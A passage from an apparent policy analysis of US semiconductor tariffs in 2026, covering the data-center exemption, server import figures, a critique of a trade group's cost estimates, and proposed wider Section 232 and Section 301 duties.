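USTR's fact sheet excludes "all articles and parts of articles subject to section 232 tariffs" from the forced-labor duties, so an H200 board subject to the chip duty is not also charged the 10% forced-labor duty on products of Taiwan. Importers claim this exclusion under heading 9903.05.90, which covers "semiconductor articles" along with metals, vehicles and wood products.

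Juno Logistics says that semiconductor content alone does not qualify a good for this exemption, and that the good must fall under one of the Section 232 provisions the exemption identifies. This reading fits the heading better than an exemption for every chip, because the heading refers to a defined group of articles. Baker McKenzie's summary could suggest the broader reading, since it lists "semiconductors" among the excluded Section 232 goods. Under the narrower reading, memory chips would need the separate product exemption, because their code is outside the chip duty.

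The Customs guidance doesn't make clear whether a server that enters under the data-center exemption is "subject to" a Section 232 tariff, since it falls under a Section 232 heading but the rate is zero. The question won't matter to the importer if USTR's final exemptions include code 8471.50, as they probably do.

### Additional duties on six sample imports

The table shows how these rules applied in late August 2026. It excludes ordinary duties and any antidumping or countervailing duties, which offset unfairly low prices and foreign subsidies. The chip duty applies to neither AI server, because each either has accelerators outside the performance windows or has an exempt use. "Unconfirmed" marks answers that depend on the exact codes in the final exemption list or in the current metals and China duties.

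| Good, late August 2026 | Chip duty | Forced-labor duty | Metals and older China duties | Total additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 SXM board from Taiwan, entering for export testing | 25% | None, because the chip duty applies | None | 25% |
| AI server from Mexico | None | None if it is a Mexican product entering duty-free under the USMCA | Metals: unconfirmed | Probably 0% (unconfirmed) |
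| AI server from Taiwan | None | Probably none, otherwise 10% (unconfirmed) | Metals: unconfirmed | Probably 0% (unconfirmed) |
| Memory chips from South Korea | None | None | None known | 0% |
| Laptop from Vietnam | None | Probably none, otherwise 12.5% (unconfirmed) | Metals: unconfirmed | Probably 0% (unconfirmed) |
| Game console from China | None | Probably 12.5% (unconfirmed) | China: probably none (unconfirmed). Metals: unconfirmed | Probably 12.5% (unconfirmed) |

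## How much trade entered without paying the duty

American importers paid the chip duty on very few of the servers they brought in during the first half of 2026. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, an article for the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) counts $143.2 billion of "computer processing units" that entered in those six months without "meaningfully paying" the duty, and attributes this to the data-center exemption. The import figure fits the other trade data, but the explanation is probably wrong for most of the machines, because they contained no chip inside the performance windows and needed no exemption.

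If so, ending the exemption alone would raise far less than $35.8 billion, which is 25% of $143.2 billion. A new duty that also dropped the performance windows could raise much closer to that amount.

### What the $143.2 billion covers

The $143.2 billion figure probably comes from US customs statistics for 8471.50, the code for servers and some desktop PCs, because the phrase "computer processing units" closely matches the tariff schedule's wording for that code. If so, the figure includes many machines unrelated to AI but leaves out accelerator boards imported separately under 8473.30, so trade under the annex's three codes was larger than $143.2 billion.

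Most of the machines came from Taiwan and Mexico. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports research by the Mexican bank Banamex, which puts server imports for the half-year at $72.2 billion from Taiwan and $60.4 billion from Mexico. The combined $132.6 billion is about 93% of Hsiao's $143.2 billion total. The article also puts Taiwan's share of US server imports at 36% and Mexico's at 34.5%. These cannot be shares of Hsiao's total, because Taiwan's $72.2 billion is about half of it. The percentages probably refer to a wider category of computer equipment, so the dollar amounts are more useful here.

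The country figures show where the machines were last assembled or processed, and much of the hardware from Mexico started out in Taiwan. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025.

For the change on a year earlier, the closest published figures are for computers in general:

| Category | Period | Imports | Change on a year earlier |
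|---|---|---|---|
| "Computer processing units" | First half of 2026 | $143.2 billion | At least 41% (see below) |
| All computers | First half of 2026 | $194.4 billion | Up 92%, from $101.4 billion |
| Computers, magnetic readers and peripherals | All of 2025 | $251.0 billion | Up 79% |

The second row comes from Mondaq's *AI, Tariffs & The New U.S. Trade Map*, a podcast in which trade analysts go through Census Bureau data. The third comes from Opportimes (2026), a Mexican business site. The description in the third row matches heading 8471 as a whole. Mexico supplied $89.9 billion of the total in that row, Taiwan $85.5 billion, Vietnam $33.8 billion and Thailand $20.8 billion.

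Imports of processing units rose by at least 41%, from at most $101.4 billion in the first half of 2025 to $143.2 billion. The true increase is probably much larger, because the $101.4 billion covers all computer imports, including laptops and other equipment.

Imports kept growing in July, when computer imports rose by $6.9 billion and computer accessory imports by $6.6 billion, according to *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026).

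Some of the growth came from more valuable machines. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, examines Census data on processing units from Mexico. The number of units fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell another 24% from a year earlier, while value more than doubled. CCIA concludes that servers have become more expensive and that Mexico is not sending more of them. The way customs counts servers may partly explain these figures. A GB300 rack and one of its 18 trays can each enter as a single good under 8471.50, so a shift from trays to whole racks would reduce the number of units even if the amount of hardware grew.

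### Whether the exemption or the definition kept servers untaxed

Stan also writes that the exemption has kept the duty off the AI buildout. This can be true only of machines containing a chip within the performance windows, because other machines enter free of the duty under heading 9903.79.02 regardless of their use.

Many servers have no AI accelerator, and their central processors are far too slow to fall within either performance range the tariff covers. World Journal's *全球伺服器廠營收 Q1增加30%* reports estimates by the research firm IDC for the first quarter of 2026, when manufacturers worldwide sold $122.6 billion of servers. Servers with GPUs brought in $68.9 billion and those with other accelerators $17.7 billion. That leaves $36.0 billion, or about 29%, for servers without an accelerator.

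This share may have grown in the spring. DIGITIMES's *產銷調查* (2026), a survey of server production, found that large US cloud companies bought 11.6% more servers in the second quarter than in the first. Much of their new capacity was computing and storage servers built around central processors, because AI agents need more of that kind of computing.

Most of the servers that did have accelerators were probably outside the duty too. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* describes Blackwell as Nvidia's current generation and Vera Rubin as newly launched, which would make the H200 two generations old when the duty began. The Blackwell chips in the chip-by-chip table are too fast to fall within either of the duty's performance windows. Engadget's *Trump administration imposes a 25 percent tariff on high-end chips* notes that Trump approved the H200 for China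 partly because Nvidia had better products. American companies could buy those products, and operators building new AI data centers had good reason to. Accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves would each need the same technical test.

The exemption mattered for servers with an H200 SXM, an MI325X or another chip inside the tariff's windows. Some American operators presumably still bought these servers, to expand existing clusters or because newer chips were scarce. Hsiao's explanation is therefore right for part of the trade, but probably a small part. There is no public figure for how many of these servers they bought.

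Part of the $143.2 billion also entered before the duty took effect on 15 January. If imports arrived at an even pace over the half-year, about $11 billion of them came in during the first two weeks of January.

### What ending the exemption could raise

The most the government could have collected on these machines is:

25% × $143.2 billion = $35.8 billion

That figure covers six months, and at the same pace it would be $71.6 billion over a year. Reaching that total would require every machine to contain a covered chip and to qualify for no exemption except the one for data centers. Importers would also have to keep buying the same machines after the exemption ended.

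The result depends mostly on the share of the $143.2 billion that consists of machines with a covered chip:

| Share of import value with a covered chip | Duty for the half-year |
|---|---|
| 100% | $35.8 billion |
| 71% | $25.3 billion |
| 20% | $7.2 billion |
| 5% | $1.8 billion |
| 1% | $0.4 billion |

The 71% is IDC's worldwide share for servers with any accelerator, and using it here assumes all of those accelerators fall inside the windows. American server imports may include a larger share of AI servers than the world average, so $25.3 billion is not a strict limit. The three lower shares are only illustrations, but the evidence on chip generations suggests the true share is closer to them than to 71%.

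Even these sums may be too high for the machines they cover. Some buyers could claim another exemption, such as the one for research, and others could switch to a B200 and owe nothing. But H200 boards imported separately would add to the total, because the $143.2 billion does not include them.

Customs and Border Protection has better data. Importers must declare one of the nine headings for any good under the three codes, so Customs could total the value of entries under each heading. The most useful totals would be for 9903.79.02 (goods outside the windows) and 9903.79.03 (the data-center exemption).

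If 9903.79.02 accounted for $130 billion of the $143.2 billion, for example, the data-center exemption could explain very little of the untaxed trade. Customs does not appear to have published totals for each code. Even if it had, the total for 9903.79.03 could overstate how much trade depended on the exemption, because an importer unsure about a chip's specifications might have claimed it for a server that didn't need it. A breakdown by ordinary tariff code and chip model would correct for this.

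The distinction between the exemption and the definition also affects what different policies would do:

| Change to the January rules | Servers that would newly owe the duty |
|---|---|
| End the data-center exemption but keep the windows | Those with an H200 SXM, MI325X or similar chip and no other exempt use |
| Drop the windows but keep all seven exemptions | Those with no exempt use, such as ordinary servers for a small commercial data center |
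| End the exemption and drop the windows | Most servers for commercial data centers, whatever chips they contain |

Only the third change would bring the duty anywhere near $35.8 billion for a half-year.

### The trade association's June estimate

CCIA has published the most widely quoted estimates of what a wider duty would cost. Its members include companies that would pay the duty, and it wants to keep the exemption. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026) estimates that a wider duty would cause losses of about $90 billion a year and put 243,000 jobs at risk.

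The $90 billion that Stan presents as the cost of removing the exemption comes from a CCIA model of a much larger change. In that model, phase two ends the data-center exemption and also extends the 25% duty to chips and all products that contain them. The performance windows no longer apply, so importers owe the duty on a server whether it has an H200, a B200 or no accelerator. They also owe it on storage and networking equipment. If Trump ended the exemption and changed nothing else, the January duty would apply to only a fraction of these goods.

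CCIA begins by working out how much the duty would add to the cost of a data center:

1. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data-center spending. This comes from a market report on 2024 that gives servers 61%, networking 10% and storage 6.5%.
2. The United States imports 80% of that equipment, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70% to 90%.
3. The duty is 25%, and buyers bear nearly all of it.

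78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

A data center that would have cost $1 billion would therefore cost $1.156 billion, an increase of 15.6%. This part of the model is fairly robust if the duty is as broad as CCIA assumes. The two ends of CCIA's range give increases of 13.7% and 17.6%. CSIS cites McKinsey estimates that servers, storage and networking make up 65.5% of spending, which would lower the increase to 13.1%.

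CCIA then applies the 15.6% to planned construction. It takes McKinsey's projection of $2.7 trillion in US data-center investment from 2025 to 2030 and subtracts a sixth to exclude 2025, leaving $2.25 trillion. The duty on that would be $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year.

The $90 billion is a separate figure. It measures investment that companies would cancel, move abroad or delay until after 2030 because of the higher cost. CCIA estimates the loss for three groups:

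| Type of builder | Share of planned spending | Share of its spending lost | Contribution to the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers and AI specialists that rely on debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies and smaller operators | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All builders | 100% | | 20% |

A loss of 20% of $2.25 trillion is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year over five years.

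The third column is the weakest part of the model, because CCIA does not base the percentages on data about how builders responded to past cost increases. It justifies the 40% by comparing the 15.6% cost increase with the annual returns that developers expect, commonly 11% to 19%, and concludes that the increase would eliminate roughly the whole margin. But a one-time cost increase can't be subtracted directly from an annual return. Suppose a project costs $100 million and earns $15 million a year. If the cost rises to $115.6 million, the return falls from 15% to about 13%. Borrowing would make the fall larger for the owners, and some projects would fail, but it's unclear why the share should be 40%. At 20%, the total loss would be $315 billion, or $63 billion a year.

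The estimate also counts a delayed project in the same way as a cancelled one if the spending moves past 2030.

CCIA assumes that each dollar of lost investment reduces GDP by about a dollar. By its own figures, imported equipment accounts for about 62 cents of each dollar invested (78% × 80%), and spending on imports does not by itself add to American output. CCIA raises the domestic share from the remaining 38 cents to 65 cents by counting the profits that American companies such as Nvidia make on chips manufactured abroad. It then multiplies by 1.7 to account for knock-on spending, which gives about $1.10. Counting those profits is reasonable, but without them the same multiplier gives only about 64 cents.

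The jobs figure comes from Okun's law, a rule of thumb that a 1% fall in output below its potential raises unemployment by about half a percentage point. A loss of $90 billion is 0.29% of GDP, which implies a 0.14 percentage point rise in unemployment, or about 243,000 people in a labor force of 170 million. The estimate doesn't account for investors putting the money into something else, or for how the government might use the revenue.

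CCIA also modeled three milder versions of the duty:

| Version | Added cost of a data center | Annual loss | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, servers taxed | 15.6% | $90 billion | 243,000 |
| 10%, servers taxed | 6.2% | $45 billion | 122,000 |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion | 98,000 |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion | 43,000 |

In this model, exempting servers helps more than cutting the rate to 10%, because servers account for most of the value of the imported equipment.

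### Why the estimate doubled in October

CCIA's October update put the loss at about $180 billion a year and the jobs at risk at 474,000. The added cost of a data center was still 15.6%, so the increase did not come from a higher duty or a wider range of taxed goods. The update describes the duty as covering "semiconductors and servers", but CCIA's June figures give an added cost of only 12.2% for servers alone. The unchanged 15.6% implies that the model still applies the duty to storage and networking equipment.

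The main difference is the amount of construction. CCIA moved the period from 2026–2030 to 2027–2031 and used a higher spending forecast. It now counts about $900 billion of spending as at risk, instead of $450 billion. If it kept the June assumption that builders would drop 20% of their plans, the new forecast is about $4.5 trillion, twice the old one. It also updated its GDP and labor force figures, which had a much smaller effect.

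The October figure therefore reflects a larger building boom and is not new evidence about how builders respond to tariffs. The doubts about the 20% loss apply to it too. CCIA also extended the argument to a possible server tariff under Section 301 and asked the government to exempt all equipment for US data centers, including those below the 100-megawatt threshold.

### Estimates by other economists

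No independent economist appears to have tested CCIA's model. *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff*, from the think tank American Action Forum, estimates the cost of the January duty instead. Based on about $241 billion of semiconductor and related imports in 2025, it estimates that a 25% duty would raise costs by nearly $31 billion a year after "various offsets". Tariff caps in trade deals and duty-free trade with Mexico and Canada reduce that to $10.1 billion. The exemptions reduce it further, to between $4.2 billion and $8.3 billion in the three main scenarios.

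Those figures describe a different duty from the one Trump imposed. The think tank did not apply the performance windows, so its estimate is too high because it includes a great many goods that were never taxable. It also assumed that the caps and the North American trade agreement would limit the duty, which makes the estimate too low, since the annex adds the full 25% to goods from every country. The first difference probably matters more, because Nvidia's figures on its China sales suggest that the company paid less than $223 million in duty in the latest quarter.

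Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that AI-related goods, from graphics processors to storage hardware, made up 23% of American imports in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI related imports add 200 billion to US trade deficit* (2026). Imports of these goods had grown 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown 3%. These figures support CCIA's premise that data centers depend heavily on foreign equipment, but they do not show how many projects a 25% duty would stop.

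Long and Ostertag argue that higher chip prices affect the whole economy, as the pandemic chip shortages did when they disrupted car and electronics production. They discuss semiconductor tariffs in general, so they do not check CCIA's figures for data centers.

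## The August 2026 reports of wider duties and fewer exemptions

All seven exemptions were still in force at the end of August 2026. Two reviews that Trump ordered in January were past their deadlines, but neither could end an exemption unless he acted again. On 27 August Politico reported that the administration was considering a second, much wider tariff, which might not have the same exemptions. Trump does not appear to have issued that tariff by 6 December.

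### The April and July reviews

Proclamation 11002 told officials to report back to the president twice:

| Deadline | Who reports | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative | Progress of the trade negotiations on chips |
| 1 July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | The market for semiconductors used in US data centers |

Both updates go to the president, and the clauses in the Federal Register that order them don't require their publication. The lack of a public document in late August therefore doesn't show whether the Secretary met the July deadline.

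Under clause 3, the duty continues past both deadlines unless the government "expressly" reduces, modifies or terminates it. The exemptions are in the same clause and have no end date. If Trump received the July update and did nothing, the rules stayed as they were.

Clause 9 requires the July update to help the president decide whether to change the duty. It does not mention the data-center exemption, but a report on the market for data-center chips would be an obvious basis for reconsidering that exemption. The clause also requires the Secretary to inform the president if the duty no longer seems necessary, so the review could lead to a narrower tariff as well as a wider one.

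Some coverage overstated the effect of the July update. Stan wrote on 27 August that the Commerce report determines whether the data-center exemption survives, and that operators were working from "an assumption rather than a settled rule". But the rule was settled for goods arriving that day, and an importer of H200 servers for a qualifying site owed no chip duty, whether or not Commerce had finished its report.

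Stan's concern makes more sense for future shipments. A company may order servers many months before they arrive, but the duty it owes depends on the rules in force when they enter the country. In January the duty took effect the day after Trump signed it, with no exception for goods already on their way. An operator planning a site for 2028 could not be sure the exemption would still exist then.

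The April update had no automatic consequence either. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* says phase two begins when the negotiations conclude, but Trump had committed only to considering wider tariffs and set no date for them. Mondaq also notes that the United States had already reached framework agreements with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, which could reduce their exposure to chip tariffs in return for investment.

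### What Politico reported

Politico based its report on eight unnamed people familiar with the discussions. One approach they described would apply the new duties to chips and to products that contain them, including laptops, game consoles and data-center servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, officials were also discussing a phase-in period, and Commerce officials had privately indicated that the January exemptions might not carry over.

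Four of the eight people said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored letting each company import a volume of chips duty-free, based on how much production it had committed to build in the United States. Technology companies objected that tariffs would make it harder and more expensive to get imported chips, and could force them to delay or cancel data centers.

Officials had not settled the rate. *Trump administration weighs sweeping semiconductor tariffs* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they were also considering separate rates and import quotas for individual countries, and that the whole framework could change substantially in the following weeks or months. Any estimate of phase two's cost, including the trade association's $90 billion, therefore assumes a rate that the administration had not chosen.

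The possibility of a wider tariff predated August. Lawder (2026) reported in *White House says 25% semiconductor tariffs a 'phase one' action* that a White House official in January called the chip duty a "phase one" action that further announcements could follow. Trump had also threatened a 100% tariff on chips made outside the United States. The August report added the types of device under discussion, Lutnick's preferred form of relief and the warning about exemptions.

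There is good reason to think officials were discussing such a plan. Eight sources is a fairly large number for a report of this kind, and Commerce had investigated products containing chips and recommended a broader second phase. However, Reuters said in *US weighs a new round of tariffs on semiconductors, Politico reports* that it could not immediately verify the account.

The report is much weaker evidence of what Trump would sign. Eleven months earlier, The Star's *Exclusive-Trump mulls tariffs on foreign electronics based on number of chips* (2025) described a plan for tariffs that could affect products from toothbrushes to laptops, but the duty that followed in January covered only a few AI accelerators and the machines containing them.

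### Repealing the exemptions or leaving them out of a new tariff

Headlines merged two different claims about the exemptions. Tom's Hardware wrote that they "may not carry over" in its article, but that they "may be scrapped" in its headline. Hsiao's headline the next day described the data-center exemption as "on the table".

Trump would have to change the January rules to scrap an exemption. An exemption that does not carry over could stay in those rules but be left out of a new tariff. Commerce officials could therefore warn companies that exemptions might not carry over without planning to scrap them.

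The lobbying that Politico described fits the second reading better. According to Mint's *Trump administration weighs semiconductor tariffs; tech industry warns of AI setback*, technology companies wanted the new duties to be more like the January ones, which had broad exemptions for data centers and other domestic uses. That request is about how to design a new tariff, although companies worried about repeal might make it too.

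The distinction matters most for servers with newer chips. The table below compares two servers for a new 300-megawatt AI campus. One contains H200 SXM accelerators, which fall within the January performance windows, and the other contains B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which are too fast for either window.

| What the president does | H200 SXM server | B200 server |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
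| Repeals the data-center exemption | 25% | 0% |
| Adds a wider tariff that copies the January exemptions | 0% | 0% |
| Adds a wider tariff without exemptions and leaves the January rules alone | Probably the new rate | The new rate |
| Adds a wider tariff without exemptions and repeals the January ones | 25% or the new rate | The new rate |

Repeal alone would therefore leave the B200 server untaxed. A new tariff without the exemptions could tax both servers even if Trump left Proclamation 11002 unchanged.

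The answers for the H200 server are uncertain because of clause 5 of the proclamation. If a covered product is subject to tariffs under both Proclamation 11002 and another Section 232 proclamation, the terms and duties of Proclamation 11002 apply. An H200 board on its way to China would therefore still be charged 25%, even if the new tariff were 15% or 40%, unless Trump changed that clause.

An H200 server for the 300-megawatt campus is a harder case because it enters at a zero rate. Customs could decide that the server is not "subject to" the January tariff, so clause 5 would not protect it from the new one. The importer could reply that the exemption is one of the "terms" that clause 5 preserves. A new proclamation would probably include its own rule on overlaps, which would avoid the dispute.

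### The official replies

A White House official told Reuters that unless the administration had announced a tariff, "any reporting about tariffs should be regarded as baseless speculation". The official did not dispute any particular detail, such as the inclusion of laptops or what would happen to the exemptions.

The rest of the statement defended the administration's efforts to bring manufacturing back to the United States. White House spokesman Kush Desai similarly told Politico that the return of semiconductor manufacturing was a top priority for Trump. In their quoted remarks, neither man denied that officials were working on a wider tariff.

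Reuters also noted that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, had said in May that no new chip tariffs were imminent. He was speaking at the expansion of a Micron memory-chip plant in Virginia. Bloomberg Tax's *US Weighs Chip Tariffs to Spur Domestic Growth, Trade Chief Says* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "not an immediate" tariff coming "tomorrow or next week". He added that talks with the industry about timing and scope were continuing, and argued that duties were important for bringing chip production back.

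Greer's statement is consistent with Politico's August report. He ruled out a tariff in the next few days, and the report came out three months later.

### How the president could widen the duty

Trump could amend the January annex or create a new tariff with its own headings. Either way, he would have to decide which products to include, whether coverage depends on a chip's performance, which uses to exempt and what value to tax. The January annex contains an example of each choice.

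#### Deleting exemption headings

If Trump deleted the data-center heading and the matching words in clause 3, importers would owe a 25% tariff on covered servers for large AI campuses, unless the servers qualified for another exemption.

Blackwell servers, laptops and consoles would still owe nothing, because the January definition already leaves them out.

The 25% heading covers only goods that meet the technical definition, so Trump would have to change that definition to extend the tariff to other goods. Deleting heading 9903.79.02, which importers use for goods outside the definition, would not make those goods taxable.

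#### Widening the performance windows

The simplest way to include Blackwell chips would be to remove the upper limits from the lower window. The duty would then cover any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) above 14,000 and memory bandwidth above 4,500 GB/s. Based on the published figures, that would include the B200, AMD's MI350X and the older MI300X.

It would still leave out the H100 and the H200 NVL, which each fall below one of those minimums. Some buyers might switch to those chips to avoid the duty. To prevent this, the administration would have to lower the minimums too.

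Widening the windows alone would leave most Blackwell servers for large AI data centers untaxed, because the data-center exemption would cover them. But importers would probably owe 25% on a Blackwell server for a new 40-megawatt commercial site.

Trump could also drop the performance test. The duty would then apply to any good under the three listed codes that contains a logic chip, including ordinary servers and desktop PCs, unless its use was exempt.

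#### Adding tariff codes

Trump would have to add code 8471.30 to the tariff to tax laptops and code 9504.50 to tax consoles. He could add heading 8542 to cover bare chips, and the relevant part of heading 8517 to cover phones.

Under the January structure, the new codes alone would not subject either device to the tariff, because neither contains a chip fast enough to meet the performance test. Trump would also have to drop that test and probably the consumer-electronics exemption, whose examples include personal computing and gaming.

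Even if Trump made only the first two changes, importers would have more paperwork. Companies that import laptops can currently ignore the chip duty, but they would then have to declare an exempt use for each shipment and might have to keep proof of it.

A practical reason to include finished devices in a wider tariff is that a company could avoid a duty on bare chips alone by having the chips built into laptops abroad, while a company assembling laptops in the United States would have to pay. Chip producers told the Taiwanese news site UDN that they ship mainly to assembly plants. Unless those plants are in the United States, mainly buyers further down the chain consider the tariff on finished products, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

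#### Taxing only the chips inside a device

In September 2025, The Star described a plan for Commerce to charge a percentage of the estimated value of a product's chips. The January duty instead applies to the full value of a product that contains a covered chip.

The two methods give very different results for a laptop. The example below uses invented prices and assumes a 25% rate, no exemptions and no performance test.

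| Product | Declared value | Value of its chips | Duty on the full value | Duty on the chips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell server | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Laptop | $1,000 | $250 | $250 | $62.50 |
| Game console | $300 | $100 | $75 | $25 |

Taxing only the chips cuts the laptop's duty by three quarters but the server's by one quarter, because chips account for most of the server's value. This would soften the tariff's effect on consumers more than on data centers.

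It would also be harder to administer. A laptop contains many chips, often from several suppliers, and its importer may not know what each one cost. The plan referred to an "estimated" value, which might mean that Commerce would set standard estimates instead of asking for invoices. Trump would have to decide whether American-made chips in a foreign laptop should count.

#### The combined effect

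This table shows what each change would do if the rest of the January rules stayed the same.

| Change | Blackwell server | Laptop | Game console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all seven exemptions | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Widen the windows to include Blackwell | 25%, unless its use is exempt | No duty | No duty |
| Add codes for laptops and consoles | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Add the codes and drop the performance test | 25%, unless its use is exempt | Probably no duty, because of the consumer exemption | Probably no duty, because of the consumer exemption |
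| Add the codes, drop the test and delete the exemptions | 25% of full value | 25% of full value | 25% of full value |
| Make the same three changes but tax only chip content | 25% of the chips' value | 25% of the chips' value | 25% of the chips' value |

The plan Politico described is closest to the last two rows, but its rate is unknown and it would give some relief to companies that invest in American production.

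### Lutnick's remarks and the wait for phase two

On 2 September, Lutnick confirmed part of the Politico report. In a CNBC interview, he said the administration was working on a "targeted, thoughtful tariff policy" for semiconductors, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). Asked whether he favored tying foreign companies' relief to their investment in American chipmaking, he said this was "exactly right". He pointed to the administration's pharmaceutical tariffs as a model.

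Lutnick's quoted remarks in this interview confirm that a tariff was in preparation and that he wanted relief for investors, so the report was not entirely speculation. But the remarks do not include a rate, a starting date or a list of products, and he did not address the January exemptions. The interview therefore leaves the reported duties on laptops, consoles and servers unconfirmed.

Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* calls Lutnick's plan a "broad tariff", although his own word was "targeted". The "carveouts" are for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, whereas the January exemptions depend on how the buyer will use the goods. A cloud company that builds data centers but makes no chips could qualify for the data-center exemption without benefiting directly from the carveouts.

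Little more was public by late October. CCIA wrote on 23 October that the data-center exemption was still under review, and it relied on the August press reports when it said the administration was actively developing phase two. As a trade association lobbying on the issue, CCIA would probably have cited a formal proposal if one existed.

On 26 November UDN reported that Taiwan's cabinet said Washington had not yet announced rates for a wider chip tariff. The cabinet also described the terms it had negotiated in case of a Section 232 tariff. Taiwanese chips within a quota would enter duty-free, and those above it would be charged at most 15%, with no other tariffs added. If the general US rate were lower, Taiwan would get that rate.

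A wider tariff might therefore set a lower rate for Taiwan than the January duty's 25%. The cabinet's description refers to semiconductors, and it is unclear whether the same limit would cover servers and laptops made in Taiwan.

There is no sign of a phase-two proclamation between that statement and 6 December. The January duty and its seven exemptions continued to apply.

### The November proposal under Section 301

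The administration did propose wide new tariffs in November, but under a different law. On 25 November USTR (2026) announced that its Section 301 investigations into excess manufacturing capacity had found that 14 economies had policies that unreasonably burdened American commerce. The investigations concerned factories that exist because of government support and produce more than a market would demand.

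Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains that the proposed duties would apply to all goods from those economies unless USTR exempts them. Most electronics covered by the August reports would be exempt. According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, the exemptions include servers, PCs, smartphones, storage, chips and most chipmaking equipment, but not game consoles, televisions, printers, headphones or lithium-ion batteries.

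The proposal does not cover Mexico, a major source of servers for the United States. USTR had also investigated Mexico and Norway but had not reached a decision on either.

#### The effect on game consoles

For most economies, the new rates would include the forced-labor duties that began in July, so an importer would pay only the difference. The table shows the combined rate under the two actions, with the cost for a $300 console in brackets. It leaves out the older duties on Chinese goods. The rates for Japan include any ordinary duty.

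| Origin of the console | Rate since July | Main proposal | Higher alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.5% ($37.50) | Up to 20% ($60) | Up to 40% ($120) |
| Vietnam | 12.5% ($37.50) | 20% with a trade agreement ($60) | Up to 35% without one ($105) |
| Malaysia | 10% ($30) | Up to 18% ($54) | 25% ($75) |
| Japan | 12.5% ($37.50) | 15% ($45) | 20% ($60) |

The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* gives the alternatives for China, Malaysia and Japan and explains that USTR could use them if it were dissatisfied with consultations or existing commitments. The figures for China assume that consoles get no special treatment in the annexes to its notice.

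#### Chinese computers and phones

Computers and phones from China would not be fully exempt. Mint reports an additional tariff of up to 10% on Chinese technology products. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) describes three groups of Chinese goods:

- Goods in Annex A would pay up to 10%, unless they also qualify for Annex B.
- Goods in Annex B would be exempt from the new duty.
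- All other goods would pay up to 20%, including any forced-labor duty.

Many goods in Annex A appear to be exempt from the forced-labor duties. An importer who owed nothing on a Chinese laptop under the July action could therefore owe up to 10% under the new one, or up to $100 on a $1,000 laptop.

Wiley Rein notes that the 40% alternative would cover all Chinese goods and does not expressly preserve either annex, so it could apply to servers and laptops as well as consoles. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that USTR would raise the rate to 40% if the US-China trade truce collapsed. The truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

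#### Chips as evidence and as an exemption

USTR proposed to exempt chips even though they were central to some of its findings. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion* reports that the case against South Korea rests largely on government support for chipmakers. USTR argued that Korea is expanding memory-chip production so much that it could cause a glut once the new factories open, even if demand stays high.

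CCIA had argued against such a tariff in October, saying that computing equipment was scarce. Both arguments could be right, since CCIA was describing the current market and USTR a future one. But a duty on memory chips during a shortage would raise costs for American buyers before any glut arrived, which may be one reason for the exemption. Another may be that the administration preferred to deal with chips under Section 232.

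An exemption from the Section 301 duties would not stop Trump from taxing the same chips and servers under Section 232. Taiwanese companies understood this, and UDN described Section 232 as their next test.

The two laws would still interact. According to Hunton, most of the November notices exempt a list of goods already subject to Section 232 tariffs, but the notice for China has no such list. If phase two included game consoles, a console from Japan might face the Section 232 duty instead of the Section 301 duty, while a console from China might face both, depending on the final text of each measure.

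None of the November duties was in force by 6 December. USTR was accepting comments until 5 January 2027 and planned to begin hearings on 25 January. Mint gives 11 March as the deadline for a final decision. The duties would normally begin within 30 days of that decision, but USTR could delay them for up to six months in some circumstances.
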